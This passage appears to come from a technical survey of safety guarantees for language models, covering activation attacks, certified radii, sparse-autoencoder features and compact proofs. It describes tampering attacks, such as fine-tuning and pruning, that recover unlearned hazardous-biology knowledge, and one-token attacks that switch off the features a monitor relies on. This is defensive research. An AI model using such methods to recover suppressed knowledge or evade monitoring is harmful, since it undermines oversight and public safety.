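On an input with the factors, the strength is 5. If ε is 4, the adversary can raise a only from 0 to 4, and the model behaves perfectly at every point within the radius. If ε is 6, some perturbations cause misbehaviour, but the output stays at exactly 0 until a passes 5, so an optimiser that follows the slope gets no signal to increase a. With thousands of other activations to change, it is unlikely to increase a by chance.

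Prompts of different lengths are also difficult to compare. A language model produces one activation vector for each token, and the perturbation changes these vectors without adding new ones. A jailbreak that wraps a 20-token request in 200 tokens of instructions produces 220 vectors, while the request alone produces 20, so the distance between the two sets of activations is undefined. Comparing only the 20 vectors that belong to the request would leave out the other 200, which also affect the model's answer.

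The attack radius can lose its meaning because training can enlarge the activations and shrink the weights applied to them without changing the network's function. The attack then looks weaker, even though the model is no safer on any prompt.

Most perturbed activations can't be produced by any prompt, so latent adversarial training can also train a model against attacks that no prompt could reproduce. There are only about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If each token has an activation of 4,096 numbers, a perturbation can vary in 81,920 dimensions, and a box in that space has about 10²⁴⁶⁶⁰ corners. Prompts therefore reach very few of the possible points. A successful activation attack doesn't show that any prompt would have the same effect, and training against it may make the model less capable or more likely to refuse, for no benefit.

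Casper and colleagues consider unreachable activations useful because they may represent failures that the developer has not found. They clip the adversary's perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch to keep it away from irrelevant regions. The clipped region resembles the boxes that Cheng and colleagues built from recorded activations for a driving network, and it can have the same two faults. It contains many unreachable points, and it may leave out the activation of an unusual prompt.

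### Activation attacks as a forecast of prompt attacks

Even without a guarantee, activation attacks could be useful if they reliably predicted what prompts can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tests whether they do, and compares the approach to testing a building under loads greater than those it will carry. The analogy is imperfect because perturbations and prompts, unlike loads, can't be ordered on a single scale. A beam that bears two tonnes will normally bear one, but only experiments can show whether activation attacks predict the effects of prompts.

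The researchers took Llama-3-8B and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They kept eight versions from each training run and added one published model, which gave 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- One perturbed embeddings.
- One perturbed activations at layer 5.
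- One pruned away 15% of the weights.
- One fine-tuned the model on unrelated, harmless text.
- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other through a small add-on.

None of the unlearning methods used the five prompt attacks in training, so these attacks could stand in for ones not yet invented. The table shows how accurately the best version from each of several methods answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

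| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Training against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

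Models trained here with representation misdirection recovered more knowledge under both kinds of attack when perturbed activations were added to the training. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that adding them helped on a different model. Only the last method appeared to withstand tampering, and its models could barely write fluent text.

Across the 65 models, activation attacks, perturbed embeddings, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all tended to recover more knowledge from models where prompt attacks also recovered more. Most of the models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, which weakens this evidence, so Che and colleagues use their p-values only as a rough guide. They also predicted the result of the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt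 attacks. Replacing some of them with tampering attacks gave a modest but useful increase to 0.83.

A correlation between the results of activation attacks and prompt attacks does not make the activation results an upper limit on the prompt results. If activation attacks recovered 5, 10 and 15 percentage points on three models and prompt attacks recovered 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be perfect, but the activation attacks would underestimate the danger by half on every model.

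For a cautious estimate, Che and colleagues used two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, which affect every token of every question. Their activation attack had to find one bounded perturbation, at one layer, for the few words that introduce the quiz, and it had to work for all questions. Fine-tuning also partly reverses the training that suppressed the knowledge, so it doesn't need a prompt that leads to that knowledge. A single update on 64 examples recovered more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

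This also makes the estimate coarse. After tampering, five of the six unlearned models that could still write fluently scored between 57% and 66%, and the sixth scored 71%, about the same as the original model.

Under the best prompt attack, these six ranged from 28% to 39%. An estimate of roughly 65% for nearly every model is cautious, but it barely helps identify which models resist prompt attacks. It is more informative for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune those.

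Tampering attacks predicted the success of prompt attacks less well when the prompt attack was less familiar. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on only 60 of the 65 models. The correlations also weakened, remaining clear for pruning and harmless fine-tuning but not for perturbed activations. In a parallel test with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

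Latent adversarial training has not made models resistant to fine-tuning either. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open models against nine tampering attacks, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, scored at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under its worst attack.

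### Certified radii in activation space

A *certified radius* is a proved distance within which no perturbation of an activation changes the decision, so there is no need to trust the optimiser to find the worst perturbation. In the two-activation model, the radius is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Before training it is 2/5 = 0.4, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can change the decision. After the training step it is 3/4.9 ≈ 0.61, which proves that no perturbation of length 0.5 can.

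Verification would also solve part of the problem with the hidden switch. With a radius of 6, a complete verifier would eventually find the misbehaviour that the optimiser missed, because a verifier does not rely on gradients. With a radius of 4, it would correctly prove that the model is safe within that distance, but the model would still misbehave when given the factors.

Such exact calculations are rarely possible for real networks. Even for small image classifiers, Hanspal and Lomuscio verified only up to a radius of 0.01 when all latent coordinates could vary. For the later layers of a large language model, bounds carried through many transformer layers would almost certainly be vacuous.

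Randomised smoothing, with the noise added to the activations, could in principle provide a statistical certificate. If the model refuses with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.99 this is 2.33σ, so certifying the radius of 6 that Merzouk and colleagues used in training requires σ ≈ 2.6.

In an activation of 4,096 numbers, noise of that size has a typical length of 2.6 × √4096 ≈ 165, more than 27 times the certified radius. Random noise does less damage than a chosen perturbation of the same length, but with this noise added, the model would still have to refuse a harmful request in 99% of runs and answer harmless requests sensibly.

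Any certified radius must still be translated into a guarantee about inputs. For images, dividing the radius by the largest factor by which the encoder can magnify a change gives a radius in pixel space. Tokens are discrete, so for text one would instead have to show that every rewording of a request, including those with extra tokens, produces activations inside the certified region.

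## Whether sparse features match what the model computes

A box of activations is hard for people to judge because its sides are ranges of unnamed numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that people can label, such as "laboratory procedures" or "insults". A developer could then try to prove that a model refuses whenever the feature for pathogens is active. The proof would cover requests about pathogens only if those requests activate the feature and the network containing it behaves like the model.

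### How researchers obtain and label features

A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it in a stack of blocks. Each block first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens, then transforms each token's vector separately with a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a much wider network whose features are meant to be more specific.

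For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ h.

The vector z contains the strengths of the features, and training sets the weights W and b. The function φ makes most features zero. It can be a ReLU, or a rule called TopK that keeps only the k largest values. With a ReLU, training typically minimises

‖h − SAE(h)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, and the second penalizes having many features active at once. One autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-2 turns 768 activation values into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical token.

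A *transcoder* has the same form, but it imitates the output of the MLP instead of rebuilding its own input:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h).

An autoencoder thus describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far the activation extends in each direction and keeps only the strongest feature. For the activation h = (0.6, 0.9), the strengths are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.08, so only the third feature is active. The decoder returns 1.08 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.65, 0.86), which matches each number in h to within 0.05.

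Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. To score the description, they give it to a language model with new passages and ask the model to predict which ones activate the feature. The description scores well if the predictions are right.

### Five requirements for a guarantee

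A guarantee that relies on features makes five demands:

1. *Small reconstruction error*: the replacement network's output stays close to the model's on every input that the guarantee covers.
2. *Stability under rewording*: the relevant features stay active when a user expresses the same meaning in other words.
3. *Uniqueness*: another training run on the same model and data finds the same features.
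4. *Completeness*: every concept that could lead to unsafe behaviour has a feature.
5. *Correct labels*: each feature is active when its label applies and inactive when it does not.

A replacement network can be perfectly stable even if nobody can learn anything about the model from it. Ladner and Althoff imagine one, for example, in which the same harmless features are active on every input.

An autoencoder can also have a small error and still omit a dangerous concept. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.4), and the second number is above zero only if the request concerns a pathogen. An autoencoder without a feature for pathogens returns (10, 0), which is off by 0.4. But if a later layer multiplies the second number by 20, the result is 8 with the original activation and 0 with the autoencoder's output.

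### How large the reconstruction error can get

Ladner and Althoff bound the reconstruction error for every activation in a set H, not just the average error on a sample of text. They call a replacement network *δ-equivalent* to the model on H if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h ∈ H (autoencoder)

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h ∈ H (transcoder).

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest error in any coordinate. To find the smallest δ that they could prove, they proceeded as follows:

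1. They took sentences from Wikipedia and picked a word with several senses in each.
2. They reworded the text before that word and recorded the word's activation at one layer for each version.
3. They built a box from the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
4. They joined the model's layer and its replacement into one network that outputs the difference between the two, and asked a verifier to prove that the difference stays within δ throughout the box.
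5. They lowered δ after each proof and raised it after each failure, until they had narrowed down the smallest provable value.

Separately, an optimiser searched the box for the activation with the largest error. The true worst error lies between the largest error the optimiser found and the smallest δ the verifier proved.

For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified error was typically below 1. Rewording a sentence can change the model's activations by about 1, so even this bound allows an error as large as that change. The certified errors grew in later layers. Looser bounds cannot fully explain this, because the optimiser also found larger errors there. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, which is unsurprising because they have to approximate a computation, not just reconstruct their input. The trend with depth can differ for averages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal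 (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify a model's overall loss rather than the error in each coordinate, and found later layers of Llama-3-8B easier to certify.

Bounding the error may not be enough to determine which features are active. Ladner and Althoff used an autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which it keeps 32 at a time, for layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by Meta. When they changed one word per sentence, the median worst error was between 0.055 (found by the optimiser) and 0.225 (certified). When a language model reworded the text, it was between 0.187 and 1.935. In the second case, the verifier could determine whether a feature was active for only a handful of features, both on average and at the median. It could not determine this for 131,037 of them.

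Ordinary training does not optimize an autoencoder for accuracy on such boxes, so Ladner and Althoff retrained the one at layer 6 of GPT-2 with an extra penalty on the size of the error range that a verifier computes. This cut the certified error by roughly 90%. They also report that the volume of the error range shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is the same 90% reduction compounded over 768 coordinates.

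The bound is still very loose after retraining. The median certified error was 50.5, and the error was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The rewordings moved no coordinate by more than about 0.7 from the centre of a typical box, so the median certified error is about 70 times the largest change it is supposed to help explain.

Ladner and Althoff also tested boxes in which every coordinate may vary by the same amount. The table gives the median certified error at layer 6.

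| Each coordinate may vary by | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| ±0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| ±0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| ±0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining nearly tripled the certified error in the smallest box, where the bounds can't be very loose. The retrained autoencoder is therefore probably less accurate on the original sentence and better only over a wider range. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge some loss of accuracy on unchanged sentences and compare it to the loss that adversarial training usually causes.

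### From one layer to the whole model

These proofs start from activations that the researchers sampled at each layer, not from the sentence, because bounds carried forward from the synonym hulls become too loose. A new input may therefore produce activations outside the verified set, as with the boxes that Cheng and colleagues built for a driving network.

One proposal is to verify each block separately and then connect the results. Suppose the verifier shows that block 1 maps every activation in box A into box B′, and the proof for block 2 starts from box B. If B′ fits inside B, the two proofs can be joined. Repeating this for all blocks would cover the whole model.

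So far, the sampled boxes are too small to contain the bounds on what the previous block might produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times larger. Enlarging it would make the certified error much larger too. In the table above, a fivefold increase from ±0.1 to ±0.5 raises the retrained autoencoder's certified error almost 200-fold. The developer could instead retrain the model itself so that its blocks amplify changes less, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole language model.

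### What rewording does to the strongest features

A small change in an activation can switch which feature is active, and so completely change the label a person would read, even if the autoencoder is working as designed. In the example with three features, the activation (0.31, 0.90) gives strengths of 0.31, 0.90 and 0.906, so the third feature is active. If the first number falls to 0.29, the third strength drops to 0.894 and the second feature becomes active instead.

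Ladner and Althoff measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two sets of 20 share s features, the index is

s / (40 − s).

Sharing 10 of 20 features gives 0.33, and sharing all of them gives 1. The table shows the index for the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, averaged over all layers of each model.

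| Model and replacement network | One synonym | All content words replaced | Reworded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
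| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the least stable layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the index was 0.27 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.05 after the text was fully reworded. An index of 0.05 means that only about 2 of the 20 features remained.

However, these numbers come from an optimiser, not directly from reworded sentences. For each sentence, it searched the box around the recorded activations for the point that changed the features most, and that point may not correspond to any sentence.

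The paper's main example has the same weakness. It starts with the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" have biological labels, such as "mold growth and health implications". Ladner and Althoff replaced "someone" with "somebody", made similar swaps, and built a box around the resulting activations. An optimiser then found a point in the box where none of the four biological features was in the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features might let the request through at that point, but the paper does not show that "somebody" or any other word produces those activations.

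Tests on real text do support the general concern. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how changing a single token in a prompt affected autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. When an optimiser chose the token, typically only 20% to 30% of the strongest features stayed the same. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted.

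An ordinary synonym changed fewer of the strongest features, leaving 66% to 73% of them in place, or a Jaccard index of about 0.5 to 0.6. That is within the range that Ladner and Althoff found for one synonym, although the two teams read the features at different positions in the text. But no synonym switched off any of the five strongest features that Li and colleagues selected for each input. A monitor that relies on a few strong features may therefore withstand ordinary changes in wording much better than expected from the overlap figures, while remaining vulnerable to an attacker.

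### Whether the model or the autoencoder is unstable

Features that change when a text is reworded may still be faithful, because the model may compute something different for the new wording. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. They consider it reasonable to attribute much of the instability to the model.

The 21% shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not how much of the change in features this sensitivity explains. When two words are almost equally likely, the predicted token can change even if the computation changes very little, and the computation can also change a lot without affecting the predicted token.

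Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that the autoencoder is the source of the feature changes. They trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict whether a concept, such as harmfulness, is present in a prompt. After the one-token attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in many cases no more often. The model's activations therefore still contained the broad concept, even though most of the strongest features had changed. But each probe detects only one concept, and the new token may really have altered some of the many details that the features describe.

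Whether the instability comes from the autoencoder or the model matters for a guarantee mainly because the remedies differ. If it comes from the autoencoder, a better autoencoder could fix it. If it comes from the model, a faithful autoencoder has to reflect it, and no property that depends on those features can hold for all rewordings until someone changes the model.

The same bounds that limit the error can also prove that a feature stays among the strongest. Suppose we track the top two of four features, and the verifier gives these ranges for their strengths over the box:

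A: 5 to 7

B: 3 to 6

C: 2 to 4

D: 0 to 1

Feature A is certain to stay in the top two, because only B could reach A's minimum of 5. The test can't prove the same for B, because both A and C could exceed its minimum of 3. For GPT-2's retrained autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff could use this test to prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features are certain to stay in the top 20.

This number somewhat understates the stability of the features, because the test lets each strength vary independently. The retrained autoencoder also has only about 14 active features on an average sentence, compared with 74 before. At least six of its "top 20" are therefore typically inactive, so their ranking is meaningless.

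### Different runs and missing features

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then check the list for dangerous ones. This assumes that there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

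One study paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. It counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

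Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. Features matched less often in larger dictionaries and more often after longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders, had found that over 90% of features matched, and Paulo and Belrose confirm that ReLU autoencoders are more stable than TopK ones. Reproducibility therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder is designed and trained, but larger dictionaries and newer designs have tended to reduce it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

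A proof about one autoencoder stays valid even if a second training run would have produced different features. The disagreement between runs is a bigger problem for completeness. Some features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the second autoencoder had no close counterpart. A run can also miss a concept that matters for safety. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way of dividing up activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

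An autoencoder can also miss a concept because of its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them. Suppose every text in the training data about disabling a security camera is a crime story. One feature can then represent both the fiction and the act, and nobody knows how it will behave when a user asks about the act outside a story.

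Ladner and Althoff suggest that if the error stays large despite retraining, there may be too few features. This check could reveal some gaps, but a small error does not show that there are enough features. As the example of the activation (10, 0.4) shows, a missing concept can add only a small error and still matter if later layers amplify it.

### What a good label score means

A label can very accurately predict when a feature is active without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful with language.

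The researchers had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To test each label, a language model was given passages with some words marked and used the label to classify whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. In the smallest models, trained weights gave clearly better scores. In a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance.

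The likely explanation is that many features respond to particular words. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "Tuesday", and the label "mentions of Tuesday" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The usual label scores don't show this difference.

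The scores are not especially high either. They averaged 0.72 in the tests by Paulo and Belrose, where guessing would give about 0.5. In the request about culturing a sample, the eight strongest features included one labelled "copyright / licensing" and another labelled "data structures, programming, metadata". Either those labels are wrong or the features were active for reasons that the labels do not capture. A property that mentions such a feature would be about the feature's actual behaviour, which may differ from what the label suggests to a reader.

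### Sparse features against simple probes

If sparse features capture a model's concepts, they should help detect those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The researchers trained some probes on the model's activations and others on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between "yes" and "no" texts.

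To compare probes on sparse features fairly with other methods, the researchers simulated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding these probes to the developer's options improved results on new data. The developer chose such a probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result became slightly worse. Probes on sparse features brought no average improvement when there was little training data or when one answer was rare. When some training labels were wrong, they did worse on average than a simple probe on the activations.

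They also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. This is a serious weakness for safety, because attackers deliberately write unusual prompts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in another language. Irrelevant features caused part of the weakness. When a language model ranked eight features by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, results improved somewhat on this task and on a task about question answering.

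Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Linear probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did in kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers from the 113-dataset study say autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger method to compare them with. The researchers also doubt that lower reconstruction error makes features more useful. If they are right, tighter δ bounds might not make the features better for monitoring.

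Probes are also simpler to verify. A linear probe on an activation adds one weighted sum to the property, whereas an autoencoder adds thousands of features whose ranges a verifier must bound. If a developer knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe is the better starting point. It can still miss the concept, as the bend classifier in the driving network did.

### Replies in defence of sparse features

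Probes require someone to name the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues use this point to defend sparse autoencoders in a 2025 paper, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The 2025 paper's title recommends using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". On this view, the comparisons with probes tested autoencoders on the wrong task. The defence is reasonable, but it makes a guarantee harder to justify, because completeness matters most when the aim is to find an unknown danger, and there is less evidence for completeness than for any other requirement.

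Assogba and colleagues dispute the claim that sparse features work poorly for acting on known concepts. They corrected activations to counter jailbreaks, and compared corrections chosen from sparse features with corrections chosen directly from the activations. On all four models they tested, the sparse version gave a better balance between safety and usefulness, and it also worked better against kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

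The method can work even if its features don't match what the model computes, so its success is not evidence that they do. It adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the activation, which preserves the information that the features omit. It also selects the features with a statistical test that doesn't use their labels.

Li and colleagues, too, say their attacks do not discredit sparse autoencoders. They suggest using the attacks to find and filter out unreliable features. This could help a monitor, as long as the remaining features still cover the dangerous concepts.

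### How developers use feature readings

AI developers use sparse features, but in public documents they describe these features as tools for investigation. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, to investigate the model's behaviour. The card presents these methods alongside many behavioural tests. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic puts such work under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations", next to evaluations of sabotage ability.

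Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary by an outside author, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features influenced its behaviour. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

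Features do not have to meet all five demands for this purpose. If a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activates while a model works on a task, investigators can read the transcript, change the feature's strength and see whether the behaviour changes. A wrong label may waste some of their time. Taking reassurance from the absence of alarming features is riskier, because the dictionary may have no feature for what the model is doing.

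## Guarantees derived from features and circuits

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithms it has learned. Such an explanation could make a proof about the network much shorter, because someone who knows the algorithm may also know which inputs the network treats alike, and one calculation can then cover all of them. The proof must also account for everything the explanation leaves out, so a feature that is only roughly right is harder to use in a proof, though it can still give an investigator a useful lead.

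### Shorter proofs for a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

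The goal was a lower bound on accuracy over all possible sequences, rather than a guarantee around one input. There are 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on every one. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64, and four was the longest length for which this brute-force proof was feasible.

The weights implement a simple algorithm. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3) ≈ 53% of the attention. A number ten below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention. The order of the numbers and the path by which the last number bypasses the attention head have little effect.

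The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Let wᵢ be the attention weight of position i before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let cᵢ be what that position contributes to the right answer's lead over some wrong answer. Then

lead = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

The weights are positive, so the lead is positive whenever the sum in the numerator is. If we ignore order, the sum for the sequence 50, 30, 10, 20 is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 10, 10, 20, so a model that is right on those two must also be right on the first. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are only about 87,000 such combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each.

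Further shortcuts avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For example, numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the proof can assume they are all as harmful as the worst of them. The table gives the computation each proof needs and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
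| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points. Even the weakest bound in the table is above 6.1%, the accuracy of a model that always answers 63.

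The last two rows differ only in how the proof handles sums. Suppose two parts of a score both depend on a number y. The first is 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2. The second is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, in both cases give or take 1 depending on something else. Their sum is always at least 9. Bounding the parts separately gives only 0 + (−1) = −1, because each part takes its minimum at a different y, much as interval arithmetic treats two neurons as independent. The better method first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder of the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

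With the same proof method, Gross and colleagues also tended to get tighter (higher) bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. According to the explanation, attention depends on one pattern, the size of the number attended to. A model matches more closely when this pattern is stronger relative to the others. In a typical model it was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

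The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and simplifying that product causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, but the proof must then assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in real networks. If so, this problem will also affect proofs about models that people understand fairly well.

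### Two explanations of the same network

A proof can also help to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case that required such a choice. Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) studied networks that learn a *group operation*, a rule for combining two elements of a set, such as performing one shuffle of a few cards after another. The two teams' explanations both seemed to fit the same model, but their mechanisms contradict each other.

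In 2025, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned explanations of such networks into proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. A proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a plausible-sounding explanation that misses most of the computation will usually give a poor bound.

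A good bound supports an explanation more strongly than a poor bound counts against it, because a poor bound may be the result of a clumsy proof. For the transformers that find the largest number, a better way of bounding sums doubled the proved accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider compact proofs promising, because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

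So far, people have had to devise a compact proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a method that would work for any model with a crosscoder. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but a single set of active features has to reconstruct the activations at many layers. If the features explain the model well, a proof should be able to track the features through the layers instead of the activations.

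Let a be the activation before some layer f, and let r be the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. After the layer, the activation is f(a) and the reconstruction is r′. Suppose that a and r differ by at most ε, that the layer magnifies differences at most K-fold, and that applying the layer to r gives a result within τ of r′. Then

‖f(a) − r′‖ ≤ ‖f(a) − f(r)‖ + ‖f(r) − r′‖ ≤ Kε + τ.

The error after the layer is therefore at most Kε + τ, and this bound becomes the ε for the next layer. At the last layer, adding the error bound to the distance between the reconstruction and the correct output gives a bound on the model's loss.

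Repeated multiplication by K can make the bound vacuous. If K is 3 and the first error is 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × 3¹² ≈ 5,314, even if every τ is zero. If each τ is also 0.01, the bound is about 7,972.

The real error may be tiny all the same. Consider two layers,

f₁(x, y) = (3x, y/3)

f₂(x, y) = (x/3, 3y).

Each of the two layers can triple a difference, so the recursion allows for a ninefold increase. But the second layer undoes the first, so together they leave every difference unchanged. The recursion cannot account for this cancellation because it tracks only the size of the error and not its direction.

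The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for a full model, though not within a single MLP layer. They get more practical use out of τ, especially the part that comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 2 and −1.5 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The neuron outputs max(0, 0.5) = 0.5. A simplified calculation that keeps only the larger contribution gives 2, an error of 1.5. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error at a neuron cannot exceed the total size of the contributions left out.

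This suggests training the crosscoder with an *interaction penalty*, which adds the size of those smaller contributions to the loss. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average 30% of the total contribution at a neuron without the penalty. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with a 20% increase.

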